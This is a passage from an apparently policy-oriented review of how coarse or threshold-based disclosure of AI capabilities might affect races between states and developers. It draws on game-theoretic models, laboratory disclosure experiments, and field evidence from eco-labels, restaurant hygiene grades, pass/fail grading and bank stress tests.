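Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model coarse signals such as bands, but a simple calculation shows how one would change the expected gap between rivals. If two states' capabilities are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the expected gap is one third. Now suppose each credibly reveals only whether it is above 0.5. Half the time, only one state is above 0.5 and the expected gap rises to one half; otherwise, it falls to one sixth.

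In the most decisive races, bands do worse than exact figures. When the better performer always wins and enmity is 1, the race is mathematically the same as a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Capability corresponds to what the prize is worth to a bidder, performance to the bid, and safety to the winner's profit. Standard auction theory then gives the winner's chance of avoiding a disaster.

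| What each state reveals | Both on the same side of 0.5 | On opposite sides | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% | 38% | 33% |
| Above or below 0.5 | 17% | 34% | 25% |
| Exact capability | 17% | 50% | 33% |

Disclosing capabilities in bands lowers safety among closely matched states as much as disclosing exact figures does, but it reassures states that are far apart much less. A state that knows its rival's capability is 0.1 can be careful, while one that knows only that it is below 0.5 has to guard against a rival at 0.49. In this case, coarse disclosure is therefore worse than either silence or full disclosure.

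This result may not hold in less decisive races, where closely matched states have less reason to cut safety. It also assumes that both states report. If only one does, only the other learns anything about the gap.

### Noticing that a rival has sped up

Developers may also want to slow down together, which requires each to notice if the other breaks the agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Each firm can keep pace with safety and threaten to race if the other speeds up.

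If a firm's internal capability becomes visible only after a delay L, a firm that speeds up gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. When the risk of disaster is low, firms cannot sustain joint restraint, however short the delay. When the risk is high enough, they can sustain it whatever the delay. In between, they can sustain it only if L is below a certain limit.

Coarse reporting can create the same kind of delay. Suppose a firm reports only when it crosses one of several thresholds spaced w apart. If the firm speeds up just after crossing one, its rival sees nothing unusual until the firm reaches the next, w units of time later. Widely spaced thresholds could therefore undermine a shared slowdown even if every report is true and immediate.

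Faster news about a rival does not always help, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms choose when to stop for good, and each learns that the other has stopped after a random delay. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster strikes. But if each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, shortening the delay somewhat can make matters worse, because each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

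### Ambiguity in place of weapons

A state that reveals it is weak may feel forced to become stronger. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, study a small state that may secretly build advanced weapons and a big power that decides whether to attack it. The big power can be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which always attacks, or an opportunist. An opportunist attacks a state it knows to be unarmed, but attacks one it knows to be armed only if it thinks the state's leader is especially dangerous. The small state can let in inspectors, who never make mistakes.

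Suppose the small state loses 10 if it is attacked without weapons and 2 if it is attacked with them. Building weapons costs 5 and always succeeds. The big power is a hawk with probability 20 percent, an opportunist with probability 50 percent and a dove with probability 30 percent. If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed state faces a 70 percent chance of attack and an expected loss of 7. An armed state faces a 20 percent chance of attack and an expected loss of 0.4, not counting the cost of the weapons. The state builds weapons because they reduce its expected loss by 6.6, which is more than they cost.

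If nobody can see the weapons, having them does not change the chance of attack. They help only if fighting starts, so their expected value is 8 times the chance of attack. That exceeds their cost only if the chance is above 62.5 percent. In equilibrium the chance is exactly 62.5 percent, and the state builds weapons only some of the time. Doubt deters some opportunists even when the state has no weapons, so ambiguity partly replaces them.

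Ambiguity also leads other opportunists to attack by mistake, which raises an armed state's chance of being attacked from 20 percent to 62.5 percent. In this example, the small state's total expected loss is 6.25 under ambiguity and 5.4 under inspection, so it would prefer inspection. The big power, whatever its type, would prefer ambiguity because it is then less likely to face an armed opponent.

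In this model, the ambiguity can persist because unraveling can fail when there is a small chance that the state's leader would share weapons with terrorists. If the big power takes disclosure as a sign of such a leader, disclosing makes an attack more likely.

The case for ambiguity is strongest when weapons are moderately expensive. If they cost so much that the small state would not build them even under inspection, ambiguity prevents no arming. If they are so cheap that the state would almost always build them, ambiguity mostly hides information that opportunists could have used.

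For AI, this supports silence rather than coarse disclosure. The model has only two levels of capability, armed and unarmed, so a pass-or-fail report reveals everything. If the threshold were set exactly where AI systems become militarily useful, a state without such a system would gain nothing from a coarse report. A threshold elsewhere might preserve some doubt, but the state would have to know which capabilities the big power fears.

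Inspectors in this model can verify weapons but not their owner's intentions, and proof of AI capability likewise doesn't show how its owner intends to use it. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that even signals of good intentions that require a sacrifice may fail, because a sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far more powerful, and because the state's aims may change as its leaders change or its power grows.

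### When a rival plans for the worst

The usual objection to ambiguity is that a rival will assume the worst and arm itself. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented this build-up, although the Soviet Union had exaggerated its strength, not just kept quiet about it.

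Baliga and Sjöström reply that removing doubt can also cause arming, because a weak state that can no longer hide its weakness has more reason to build weapons. They cite Saddam Hussein, who refused to dispel suspicions that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies. But their argument covers only arming by the state whose weapons are in doubt. The big power in their model is already armed and chooses only whether to attack, so it cannot respond to doubt by building more weapons, the way the United States did in the 1950s.

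A coarse signal can ease a rival's fear only if it sets an upper limit. Suppose capability is measured from 0 to 1, and the rival prepares for the highest level it cannot rule out. A signal of "at least 0.6" leaves the worst case at 1, while "between 0.6 and 0.8" lowers it to 0.8. A sender worried about a rival's build-up should therefore try to prove what its system cannot do, which is harder than proving what it can do.

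### Talks that encourage arming

States may be more willing to arm if they expect an information-sharing scheme to settle later disputes peacefully. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, model two countries that secretly decide whether to arm and then demand shares of a prize. If their demands add up to more than the prize, they fight.

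Suppose the prize is worth 100, war destroys 20 of it, an armed country beats an unarmed one 75 percent of the time, and arming costs 6. The table shows the model's predictions in the equilibria that Meirowitz and colleagues study.

| How the countries settle disputes | Chance that each arms | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Demands without talks | 40% | 16% |
| Direct peace talks | 100% | 100% |
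| A mediator | 36% | 11% |

If the chance of arming stayed at 40 percent, direct talks would cut the chance of war from 16 to 13 percent by helping pairs of armed countries avoid fighting. But this also makes being armed less dangerous. With talks, being armed is worth at least 6.7, more than it costs, as long as the other side arms less than half the time, so no moderate level of arming can last. The complete collapse into war is an extreme result that depends on which of the game's many equilibria the countries reach. The incentive behind it is more general, since countries have more reason to become strong when disputes between strong countries are safer.

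The mediator avoids this problem by withholding information. Each country privately tells the mediator whether it is armed, and the mediator proposes a division. When only one is armed, the mediator usually proposes a 60–40 split in its favor, but one time in ten proposes an equal split. When both are armed, the mediator proposes an equal split about 17 percent of the time and otherwise lets them fight. An armed country offered half therefore thinks its opponent is equally likely to be armed or unarmed, and is only just willing to accept. Because it sometimes accepts half from a country it could have pressed for more, it gains less from arming than it would with direct talks.

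Meirowitz and colleagues also compare civil conflicts from 1989 to 2003. Government armies averaged about 274,000 troops when the parties only negotiated directly and about 124,000 when they used a mediator. This fits the theory, but governments with large armies may simply be less willing to accept mediation.

The mediator's proposal is a coarse signal because each side receives the same message whether its opponent is weak or strong. But it works because the mediator hears both sides in private, sometimes chooses the message at random and can credibly walk away if either side refuses. Publishing a capability band involves none of these. If two states exchanged bands to keep disputes from escalating, the exchange might work more like direct talks and give each state a stronger reason to reach the higher band.

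## Laboratory experiments on vague disclosure

The models so far assume that senders choose their best message and receivers draw the right conclusion from it. Experimenters can test both assumptions because they know the truth, can pay people to persuade or guess well, and can change one rule at a time.

### Promises and proof

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) turned the prosecutor's problem into a game. The receiver guesses the color of a ball drawn from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for a correct guess, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's color. Before seeing the ball, the sender announces a reporting rule, such as saying "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. The sender may then see the ball and secretly change the rule. The message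 follows the announced rule with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, which measures the sender's commitment.

In half of the treatments, the sender can say anything. In the other half, the sender can only name the true color or send a blank message. The players were 384 students at New York University, who each played one treatment for 25 rounds with changing partners.

With full commitment, a sender can do equally well whether or not it can lie. A sender that can lie does best by saying "red" for the red ball and for half of the blue ones, and one that can't lie does best by sending a blank message in those same cases. In both treatments, the chance of red after that message is 50 percent, just enough to persuade the receiver. With only 20 percent commitment, a sender that can't lie should reveal everything through unraveling, while one that can lie should reveal nothing because its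 messages are cheap talk.

The table gives the correlation, over the last ten rounds, between the ball's color and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. A correlation of 1 means the messages reveal the color completely, and 0 means they are useless.

| Commitment | Sender can't lie: predicted | Sender can't lie: observed | Sender can lie: predicted | Sender can lie: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
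| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Commitment moved behavior in the predicted directions, but senders who couldn't lie revealed much more than they needed to. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this to "commitment blindness", in which some senders act as if their announced rule did not bind them. When these senders can't lie, they reveal too much because they prove that the ball is red whenever they can. When they can lie, their reports reveal too little because they say "red" whatever the ball's color.

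A developer with solid evidence might likewise publish more than it needs to convince its audience. Governments have advisers who could catch this mistake, but they get less practice than the students, who saw the outcome of every round. A government makes few major disclosures and seldom learns what a different one would have achieved.

### Receivers with different standards

Receivers in the experiment broadly understood commitment, paying close attention to the announced rule when it was binding and largely ignoring it when it determined the message only a fifth of the time. But they were much less exact than the theory assumes. Fréchette and colleagues report in a supplement on a simpler treatment with 70 students, full commitment and only two messages. Receivers there guessed red just 57 percent of the time when the evidence made red at least as likely as blue, and 11 percent of the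 time when it pointed to blue.

They also reacted to the message's wording, not just to what it implied. When the evidence favored red, they guessed red 62 percent of the time if the message said "red" and 38 percent if it said "blue". Labels such as High or Critical might similarly sway an audience through their wording, in addition to what they convey about capability.

Most individual receivers were nevertheless consistent. Nearly nine in ten made over 80 percent of their guesses as if they had a fixed standard of evidence. Only a quarter had a standard within five percentage points of the rational one, and the rest were too skeptical or too easily convinced.

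These differences make it hard for a sender to set its threshold at exactly what the receiver requires. In the running example, suppose the sender knows only that the rival's requirement is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. A pass at 0.4 then satisfies the rival only half the time, so the sender wins a concession 30 percent of the time instead of 60. The best threshold is now 0.6, which satisfies even the most demanding rival and wins a concession 40 percent of the time, a third less often than if the sender knew the requirement.

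Senders respond to receivers who are harder to persuade, but not enough. In another treatment, with 72 students, Fréchette and colleagues changed the payoffs so that a rational receiver would guess red only if it was at least 75 percent sure. They measured how much higher a rational receiver's belief in red would be, on average, when the ball was red than when it was blue. In theory, this gap should have risen from 0.25 with the easier receiver to 0.63 with the tougher one, but it rose only from 0.30 to 0.42. A sizable minority of senders kept using reports that would have persuaded only the easier receiver. A government facing a wary intelligence service could make the same mistake by offering a claim that would satisfy its own public but not the service.

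### How people read silence

Unraveling depends on receivers treating silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that many receivers underestimate how bad it is. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Their stated expectations about receivers were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. Receivers, at least when they did not get repeated feedback, misjudged which senders stay silent. This was not carelessness, since their guesses matched their own stated beliefs.

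*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) measured the size of the error in a similar game, in a later experiment in Munich. Each sender had a level from 0 to 5, all equally likely. The sender earned more the higher the receiver guessed, and the receiver earned more the closer the guess was to the truth. In one treatment, with 78 subjects, senders could disclose their exact level or say nothing. Senders at 0 and 1 almost never disclosed, those at 2 disclosed 40 percent of the time, and those at 3 or more over 80 percent of the time. Silent senders had an average level of about 1.25, but receivers guessed about 1.65.

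Intelligence analysts know that silence may be a choice, so they may be less trusting than these receivers. But every receiver in Munich knew that the sender had a level it could prove, while an intelligence service often does not know whether a rival has any result to hide, as in Dye's model. The Munich receivers also lost as much by guessing too high as by guessing too low. A government that fears a surprise attack, however, may prefer to overestimate a silent rival, even if its analysts understand the game perfectly.

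### True statements that sound better than the truth

In Deversi and colleagues' other treatment, with 80 subjects, a sender could disclose any range that contained its level. The theory predicts that a sender at 3 will say "3 to 5", which amounts to "at least 3". A sophisticated receiver infers that a sender above 3 would have claimed more and guesses 3, while a naive receiver guesses 4, the middle of the range.

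The experiment found both naive and sophisticated receivers. When senders gave a vague message or stayed silent (which counts as the whole range from 0 to 5), receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom of the range and at its midpoint. On average, receivers placed the sender a quarter of the way up the range, when the sender was about an eighth of the way up. Across both treatments, Deversi and colleagues classed 57 percent of receivers as sophisticated because they hardly ever made the fully naive guess.

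Senders took advantage of the others. Senders at 2 or above most often sent the predicted message, although senders at 1 more often said nothing. Being allowed to be vague raised the average guess only from 2.66 to 2.85 across all senders, a difference that could be due to chance. Among senders who followed the theory's best strategy, it raised the average from 2.87 to 3.40.

Receivers improved with experience. In the first five rounds with vague messages, they placed senders 32 percent of the way up the range, compared with 19 percent in the last five. Their estimates were still too high after 15 rounds, even though they had learned the truth every time. A state that makes a concession because of a rival's claim, by contrast, may never learn whether the claim was exaggerated.

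Senders disclosed something 75 percent of the time when ranges were allowed, compared with 52 percent when they had to be exact or silent. Naive receivers were nonetheless more accurate under the stricter rule, by about a quarter of a level, while sophisticated receivers did about equally well under both. The difference for all receivers together was not statistically significant. It became significant, at 0.16 of a level, when Deversi and colleagues kept only the 70 percent of rounds in which senders behaved as the theory predicts, a restriction they chose after seeing the data. The experiment therefore gives a regulator concerned about the general public some reason to require exact disclosure or silence, but little reason to think this rule would benefit an expert audience.

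A rule that compels disclosure may not be enough either. Deversi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin in which senders had to reveal a number but could write it as a long sum. Senders with low numbers used this option, and it fooled some receivers who overestimated their ability to work out the total.

The Munich senders chose their thresholds after learning their levels, and many receivers assumed the lowest level in the range. In the running example, a rival that made this assumption would not concede if told "at least 0.4". The experiment did not test thresholds that someone else had set in advance, such as those in a published safety framework.

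Vagueness can also reveal something about a sender's motives. In Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed everything, while the others used vague messages. Receivers who notice this pattern will distrust a vague sender.

But in these games no third party could use a sender's number against it, so a strong sender had no good reason to be vague. An AI developer with a very strong system might say only "at least High" to keep details from competitors or attackers. A receiver that followed the sophisticated strategy from the Munich experiment would then underestimate the system. An intelligence service therefore has to judge how much the sender values secrecy as well as how much it wants to impress.

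All the senders and receivers in these games were people. Governments may increasingly use AI models to interpret a rival's statements, and those models might make different mistakes.

### When a yes-or-no answer beats a score

Coarse signals can also help a receiver that shares the sender's goals. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 professional loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or reject simplified versions of real loan applications. Each correct decision earned a 10-cent bonus. Some participants had no AI help, and others saw an AI model's score for the applicant. Three other groups saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70 percent, depending on the group.

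The line at 50 percent worked best. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory had favored it because a rational person relying only on the AI would switch from rejecting to approving at that point. Participants who saw this line were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. The 4-point gain closed 40 percent of the gap between participants who saw the full score and a perfectly rational decision-maker. Participants who saw the line also decided about 7 percent faster.

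Less information can lead to better decisions. Suppose a loan officer distrusts the AI and approves loans only when its score is at least 60. At a score of 55, she rejects a loan she should approve. If she learns only that the score is above 50, she approves, because it could be anywhere from 50 to 100. The coarse message groups the score she would misjudge with higher scores she would handle correctly.

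Participants did significantly better with the line at 50 than at 30 or 70, so it must be in the right place. In the running example, the corresponding line is 0.7, where the rival's own decision should change. A sender trying to win concessions would instead choose 0.4, and the same simplicity would then work against the rival. The loan experiment therefore applies more to an evaluator advising its own government than to one state addressing another.

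Even an evaluator's government differs from the loan officers, who lost little by not seeing the exact score because the applications gave them no useful information that the AI lacked. Intelligence analysts usually have other sources, so they may already know that a system is above the threshold. In that case, only an exact score would add anything. Experience may also reduce the benefit, since AI help improved newer specialists' decisions more than veterans'.

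Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that setting a separate threshold for each specialist would add another 2.5 points of accuracy on average and change the threshold for about 45 percent of them. Both figures are predictions from a statistical model based on many past decisions by each specialist. Nobody has a comparable record of how a particular government responds to claims about AI.

The benefits of coarsening may not carry over even to other ordinary tasks. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which online participants checked facts with AI help and did no better with coarsened scores than with full ones. The coarsened scores were averages within a range rather than a yes or no, and the participants were not specialists. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

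### Disclosing one quality of an AI system and not another

A developer can also be vague by publishing one measure but not another. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants completed tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well it would handle new cases. The experimenters varied the share of poor systems and showed participants either no scores or only accuracy. One further group faced many poor systems but saw both scores.

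When people saw no scores, they used the AI too little if poor systems were rare and too much if poor systems were common. Showing them only accuracy did not change how often they delegated to the AI, but it helped them choose better systems. This improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though it was smaller when most systems were poor.

Even participants with complete information, who saw both scores, delegated too little. They avoided the poor systems, but they delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. Their results were about 20 percent worse than if they had always delegated. Erlei and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one possible reason. A government might similarly believe a claim about a rival's AI but be unwilling to take the risk of acting on it.

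The experimenters chose which score to show and used the same one for every system, whereas a developer would choose the measure on which its own system looks best. An intelligence service therefore has to ask why the developer published that measure, much as a sophisticated receiver in Munich had to ask why a sender said "at least 3" and not "at least 4".

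## Field evidence from grades, labels and stress tests

Manufacturers, restaurants, universities and banks have used coarse signals for years, and they have far more at stake than laboratory subjects do. Researchers can often see the exact measurements behind these signals, so they can check who displays a label, who avoids it and how close each one is to the threshold.

### Voluntary and compulsory labels

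Harbaugh and Rasmusen predict that certifiers give coarse grades when they need firms to volunteer and fine ones when they do not. They checked this against a database of eco-labels, which certify a product's environmental or social effects. Of 174 voluntary labels in OECD countries, only 5 gave exact scores or more than a few levels, while all 5 compulsory labels gave fine or exact grades. Websites that review products without needing the maker's consent also mostly publish detailed scores.

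The count fits the prediction, but five compulsory labels are a small sample. Government agencies issue the labels and may favor detailed figures for reasons unrelated to participation.

The best-known pair of labels also fits the theory less well than it first appears. In the United States, an appliance may carry the voluntary Energy Star label if it uses little enough energy, and large appliances must carry the EnergyGuide label, which gives their energy use and estimated running cost. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) explains that manufacturers already had to measure energy use for the compulsory label. For most of the programme's history, they could certify their models just by sending the government a list. Applying cost almost nothing and the exact figure was already on the appliance, so the star did not need to be coarse to attract firms. Its appeal must lie mainly in its simplicity.

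### Crowding just above the line

The certification models take a sender's quality as fixed, but refrigerator makers choose how efficient to make their products. Houde tracked full-size refrigerators on the American market from 2003 to 2010. To earn the Energy Star label, a refrigerator had to use 10 percent less electricity than the legal maximum, a requirement the government raised to 15 percent in 2004 and 20 percent in 2008. Refrigerators clustered at the legal limit and at the Energy Star requirement, and few went much beyond it. Each time the requirement rose, the cluster moved to the new level, and makers dropped refrigerators that had lost the label. Certified refrigerators sold for 1 to 6 percent more, so makers had a reason to meet the requirement but little reason to exceed it.

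Students seem to respond similarly. In *Making the (Letter) Grade*, Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2022) studied first-semester students whose courses were all pass-or-fail. The letter grades underlying the pass-or-fail results fell by 0.13 grade points, which Butcher and colleagues think reflects less effort.

Scores can also cluster just above a cutoff without any real improvement. Los Angeles County inspectors score restaurants out of 100, but restaurants post only a letter grade in their windows. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, points out that this gives restaurants and inspectors a much stronger motive to manipulate scores just below a cutoff than posting the number would. After the county introduced letter grades in 1998, scores bunched suspiciously at the cutoff for an A. Jin and Leslie concluded that the grades led restaurants to improve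 their hygiene, but lenient scoring may account for part of the apparent gain.

Jin and Leslie's most widely cited result, a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that their method detects nearly the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. The whole region was recovering from the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. The paper did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's finding about hygiene.

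Crowding would make the threshold in the running example too low. Suppose a sender can raise its system's capability by up to 0.2 and does so if that lets the system pass. With the threshold at 0.4, systems that started between 0.2 and 0.4 now pass at exactly 0.4. The rival's estimate after a pass falls from the required 0.7 to 0.625, so the rival refuses. The sender then needs a threshold of about 0.54. If senders can instead inflate their scores by 0.2 without improving their systems, the threshold has to be 0.6. A rival that cannot tell improvement from inflation may insist on 0.6.

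A developer that faces restrictions once its system crosses a danger threshold has the opposite incentive, to stay just below the line.

### Do receivers treat all passes alike?

Manufacturers would have more reason to exceed the Energy Star threshold if buyers noticed the extra efficiency. Sales data from a large American retailer suggest that buyers fall into three groups (Houde 2018, *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*). Some compare running costs at local electricity prices, some look only for the label, and some ignore energy altogether.

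| Household income | Compare running costs | Rely on the star | Ignore both | Value of the star to those who rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The last column shows how much these buyers would pay for the star on a refrigerator costing about $1,300, beyond the value of the average energy savings it represents. They may enjoy buying something green or take the star as a sign of general quality. Houde inferred the groups from how sales responded to prices, electricity costs and the loss of certification, and did not observe what any buyer read.

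By these estimates, only 10 to 21 percent of buyers treat all certified refrigerators as equally efficient, but those buyers pay a lot for the label. An intelligence service is more like the buyers who work out running costs, while voters and casual investors may be more like those who rely on the label.

People may misunderstand a published score even when it is exact. San Francisco restaurants must display a numerical hygiene score. Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, asked 1,149 Californians how many restaurants in each range of scores had a high-risk violation. They guessed too few for scores of 71 to 85 and too many for 96 to 100, so they underestimated the difference between low- and high-scoring restaurants.

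Participants also overestimated how well a restaurant scoring 86 to 90 compared with others. Most inspections (59 percent) resulted in a score above 90. Showing participants the distribution of scores partly corrected this mistake. A capability label such as High has the same problem, because its meaning depends partly on how many other systems have earned it.

### Students who hid their grades

In 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, many American universities let students replace a letter grade with a plain pass. According to the unraveling argument, only students with the lowest passing grades would have done so.

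*Information-Optional Policies and the Gender Concealment Gap* (Exley, Fisman and colleagues, 2024) studied Boston University and a large public university in the Midwest, where students saw each grade before deciding whether to replace it with a pass. Students hid 52 percent of the grades that would have lowered their average at Boston University and 33 percent at the other university, and almost never hid any others. A hidden grade also didn't count toward the student's average, so hiding it could help the student even if employers guessed the grade correctly. The pandemic also gave students an innocent explanation for a pass, which people who withhold information normally lack.

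Students at Indiana University had to choose whether to disclose their final grades before they knew them. *Blind Disclosure* (Kolb, Pease and colleagues, 2023) shows that a sender in this position should disclose only if its early indications are good enough, and that greater uncertainty should reduce disclosure. The students' choices fit both predictions, but the effect of uncertainty was small. The paper's online appendix (Kolb and colleagues, 2021) estimates that removing the uncertainty would have raised disclosure by 2 to 4 percentage points. A developer deciding whether to promise publication before it tests a model faces the same kind of choice, probably with much more uncertainty.

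What people infer from silence can also depend on who is silent. At both universities Exley and colleagues studied, women were 8 to 9 percentage points less likely than men to hide a harmful grade. Students at the Midwestern university expected employers to think worse of a woman who hid a grade than of a man who did. In an experiment, real employers did draw worse inferences about women when résumés left out the grade average. A rival may likewise draw quite different conclusions about two states that both say nothing about their AI systems.

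### Strong types who decline to display a certificate

Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, decide before each hygiene inspection whether the county will post their letter grade online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that restaurants agreed for only 58 percent of inspections. Those that earned an A agreed most often, followed by those that earned a B and then those that earned a C or D, as one would expect from the unraveling argument. But among restaurants that earned an A, the cleanest disclosed less often than the others, 60 percent of the time compared with 67 percent.

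Bederson and colleagues explain this by countersignaling, in which a strong sender stays silent to set itself apart from middling ones that are eager to disclose. In support, they found that restaurants earning an A were less likely to disclose if they had better customer reviews or better past inspections. Restaurants with lower grades did not show this pattern. This is a mild test, though, because detailed inspection results stayed online in every case, and anyone could work out a silent restaurant's grade with one more click and some arithmetic. A restaurant with a good reputation might also not bother to disclose its grade.

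Harbaugh and To (2018), in *False Modesty*, collected voicemail greetings and course syllabi from economists with doctorates in 26 departments in one American state. At universities with doctoral programmes, which are generally more prestigious, 5 percent used a title such as "Dr." or "Professor" in their greeting and 1 percent used one on their syllabus. At the other universities, 27 percent used one in their greeting and 41 percent on their syllabus. Local custom could explain some of this difference, because the data compare types of university, not stronger and weaker economists within a department.

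In Harbaugh and To's model, a sender can do better by withholding good news when the receiver has some information of its own. Suppose the sender's quality q is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a certificate proves that q is at least 0.4, and the receiver separately hears a favorable report with probability q and an unfavorable one otherwise. If nobody displays the certificate, the receiver estimates q at two-thirds after a favorable report and one-third after an unfavorable one. A sender at 0.4 can then expect an average estimate of 0.47, and stronger senders can expect more. If the receiver assumes that anyone who displays the certificate barely qualified, displaying it brings an estimate of only 0.4, so everyone stays silent.

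Senders will not all stay silent if the certificate is hard enough to earn. With the threshold at 0.6, a sender who barely qualifies can expect 0.53 from staying silent and at least 0.6 from displaying the certificate. In this example, any threshold above 0.5 has the same effect. Senders' results also become public again if the grades are fine enough or if a third party publishes them.

A rival with spies has its own information, like the receiver in this model. If it already thinks a laboratory is among the world's best, the laboratory may see no benefit in announcing that it has crossed a modest threshold, so the rival should not take its silence as a sign of weakness. However, the restaurant data suggest that this exception is limited. The gap between the cleanest A restaurants and the rest was 7 percentage points, compared with about 17 between A and B restaurants.

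### Bank stress tests

A bank stress test estimates whether a bank would have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, to survive a severe recession. Regulators can compel banks to take part, so they do not need coarse results to attract volunteers. They are cautious about what they disclose because the result can itself cause a bank to fail. A bank that would survive if its investors stayed may fail if they leave, and each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

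Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner (2018) studied a regulator that knows which banks are weak. Disclosure can revive a market that has lost confidence, but it also stops weak banks from benefiting from the reputation of strong ones. Suppose banks' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a bank can raise money only if investors value it at 0.4 or more. If the regulator discloses nothing, investors value every bank at 0.5, so all of them can raise money. Publishing exact values would cut off 40 percent. Now suppose a crisis raises the requirement to 0.7. The regulator is now in the same position as the sender in the running example, and a pass mark at 0.4 lets twice as many banks raise money as exact values would. Goldstein and Leitner conclude that silence works when investors think the industry is strong, and that partial disclosure is necessary when they do not.

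This arithmetic leaves out the danger of a run. *Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) studies what a regulator should publish if it assumes that investors will respond in the way it likes least. In the model, a bank of strength θ fails if at least a share θ of its investors leave. A bank at 0.6 fails if at least 60 percent leave, and a bank above 1 survives even if everyone leaves.

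As a simple case, suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.5, and investors have no information of their own. An investor who leaves gets 0, one who stays with a bank that survives gets 1, and one who stays with a bank that fails loses 1.

| What the regulator publishes | What an investor thinks if it expects all the others to leave | Banks safe from a run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The bank has a one-in-three chance of surviving, so leave | Those above 1 (a third) |
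| Exact strength | Any bank at 1 or below will fail, so leave it | Those above 1 (a third) |
| Pass or fail, with the line just above 0.5 | A bank that passed has a better than even chance, so stay | Those that pass (nearly two-thirds) |

The pass mark nearly doubles the number of safe banks, because investors cannot tell a bank at 0.7 from one at 1.2. Banks that fail face a run, but they would also have faced one under the other two policies.

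Inostroza and Pavan find that the best policy still leads all investors to act alike when they have information of their own, as real investors do. After a pass, some investors stay because they are confident that the bank would survive anything, and others stay because they know that the confident ones will. But no investor should be able to tell which of these reasons the others have for staying. A good stress test thus makes investors' behavior predictable without making them agree on how strong the bank is.

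The main condition for a plain pass or fail to be best is that no announcement can make the more pessimistic of two investors the more optimistic one. If an announcement can do this, more detail may save more banks. A regulator that cares only about how many banks survive can also sometimes do better than a simple threshold by passing some weak banks and failing some stronger ones, because this makes it harder for investors to work out a bank's strength. That rule would be hard to defend to a strong bank that failed.

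Regulators have often published far more than a pass or fail. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and announced how much extra capital each needed. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short. Share prices responded instead to the size of the shortfall, and banks with larger shortfalls than expected lost more value. Investors would therefore have learned little from a bare list of passes and failures.

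Later American stress tests also moved markets. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner pointed out that if good news raises some banks' share prices and bad news lowers others', the average change can be close to zero even when the tests are informative. They therefore measured trading volume and the size of price movements regardless of direction, and found that both rose when results came out. The response seemed greater for riskier banks and those with more debt.

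Neither study tests the theory directly, because the theory concerns bank runs and the studies measured share prices and trading. News that moves share prices a great deal might calm depositors or frighten them. The stress test results were also published with detailed figures, so it is hard to say what effect a pass alone would have had.

In AI, the argument about runs applies where several parties depend on one another's choices. Investors may fund a developer only if they expect others to, and allies may back a state's claim only if they expect other allies to back it too. A single rival state has nobody to coordinate with, so the simpler calculation in the running example fits it better.

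### No rival to learn from the result

In most of these cases, nobody gains much by learning that a sender is strong. A competitor that wants to know how much electricity a refrigerator uses can read the compulsory label, or buy the refrigerator and measure it. Energy Star and Maricopa's letter grades simplified public information and hid almost nothing. Students and banks can conceal real information, but they worry that it would make them look weak.

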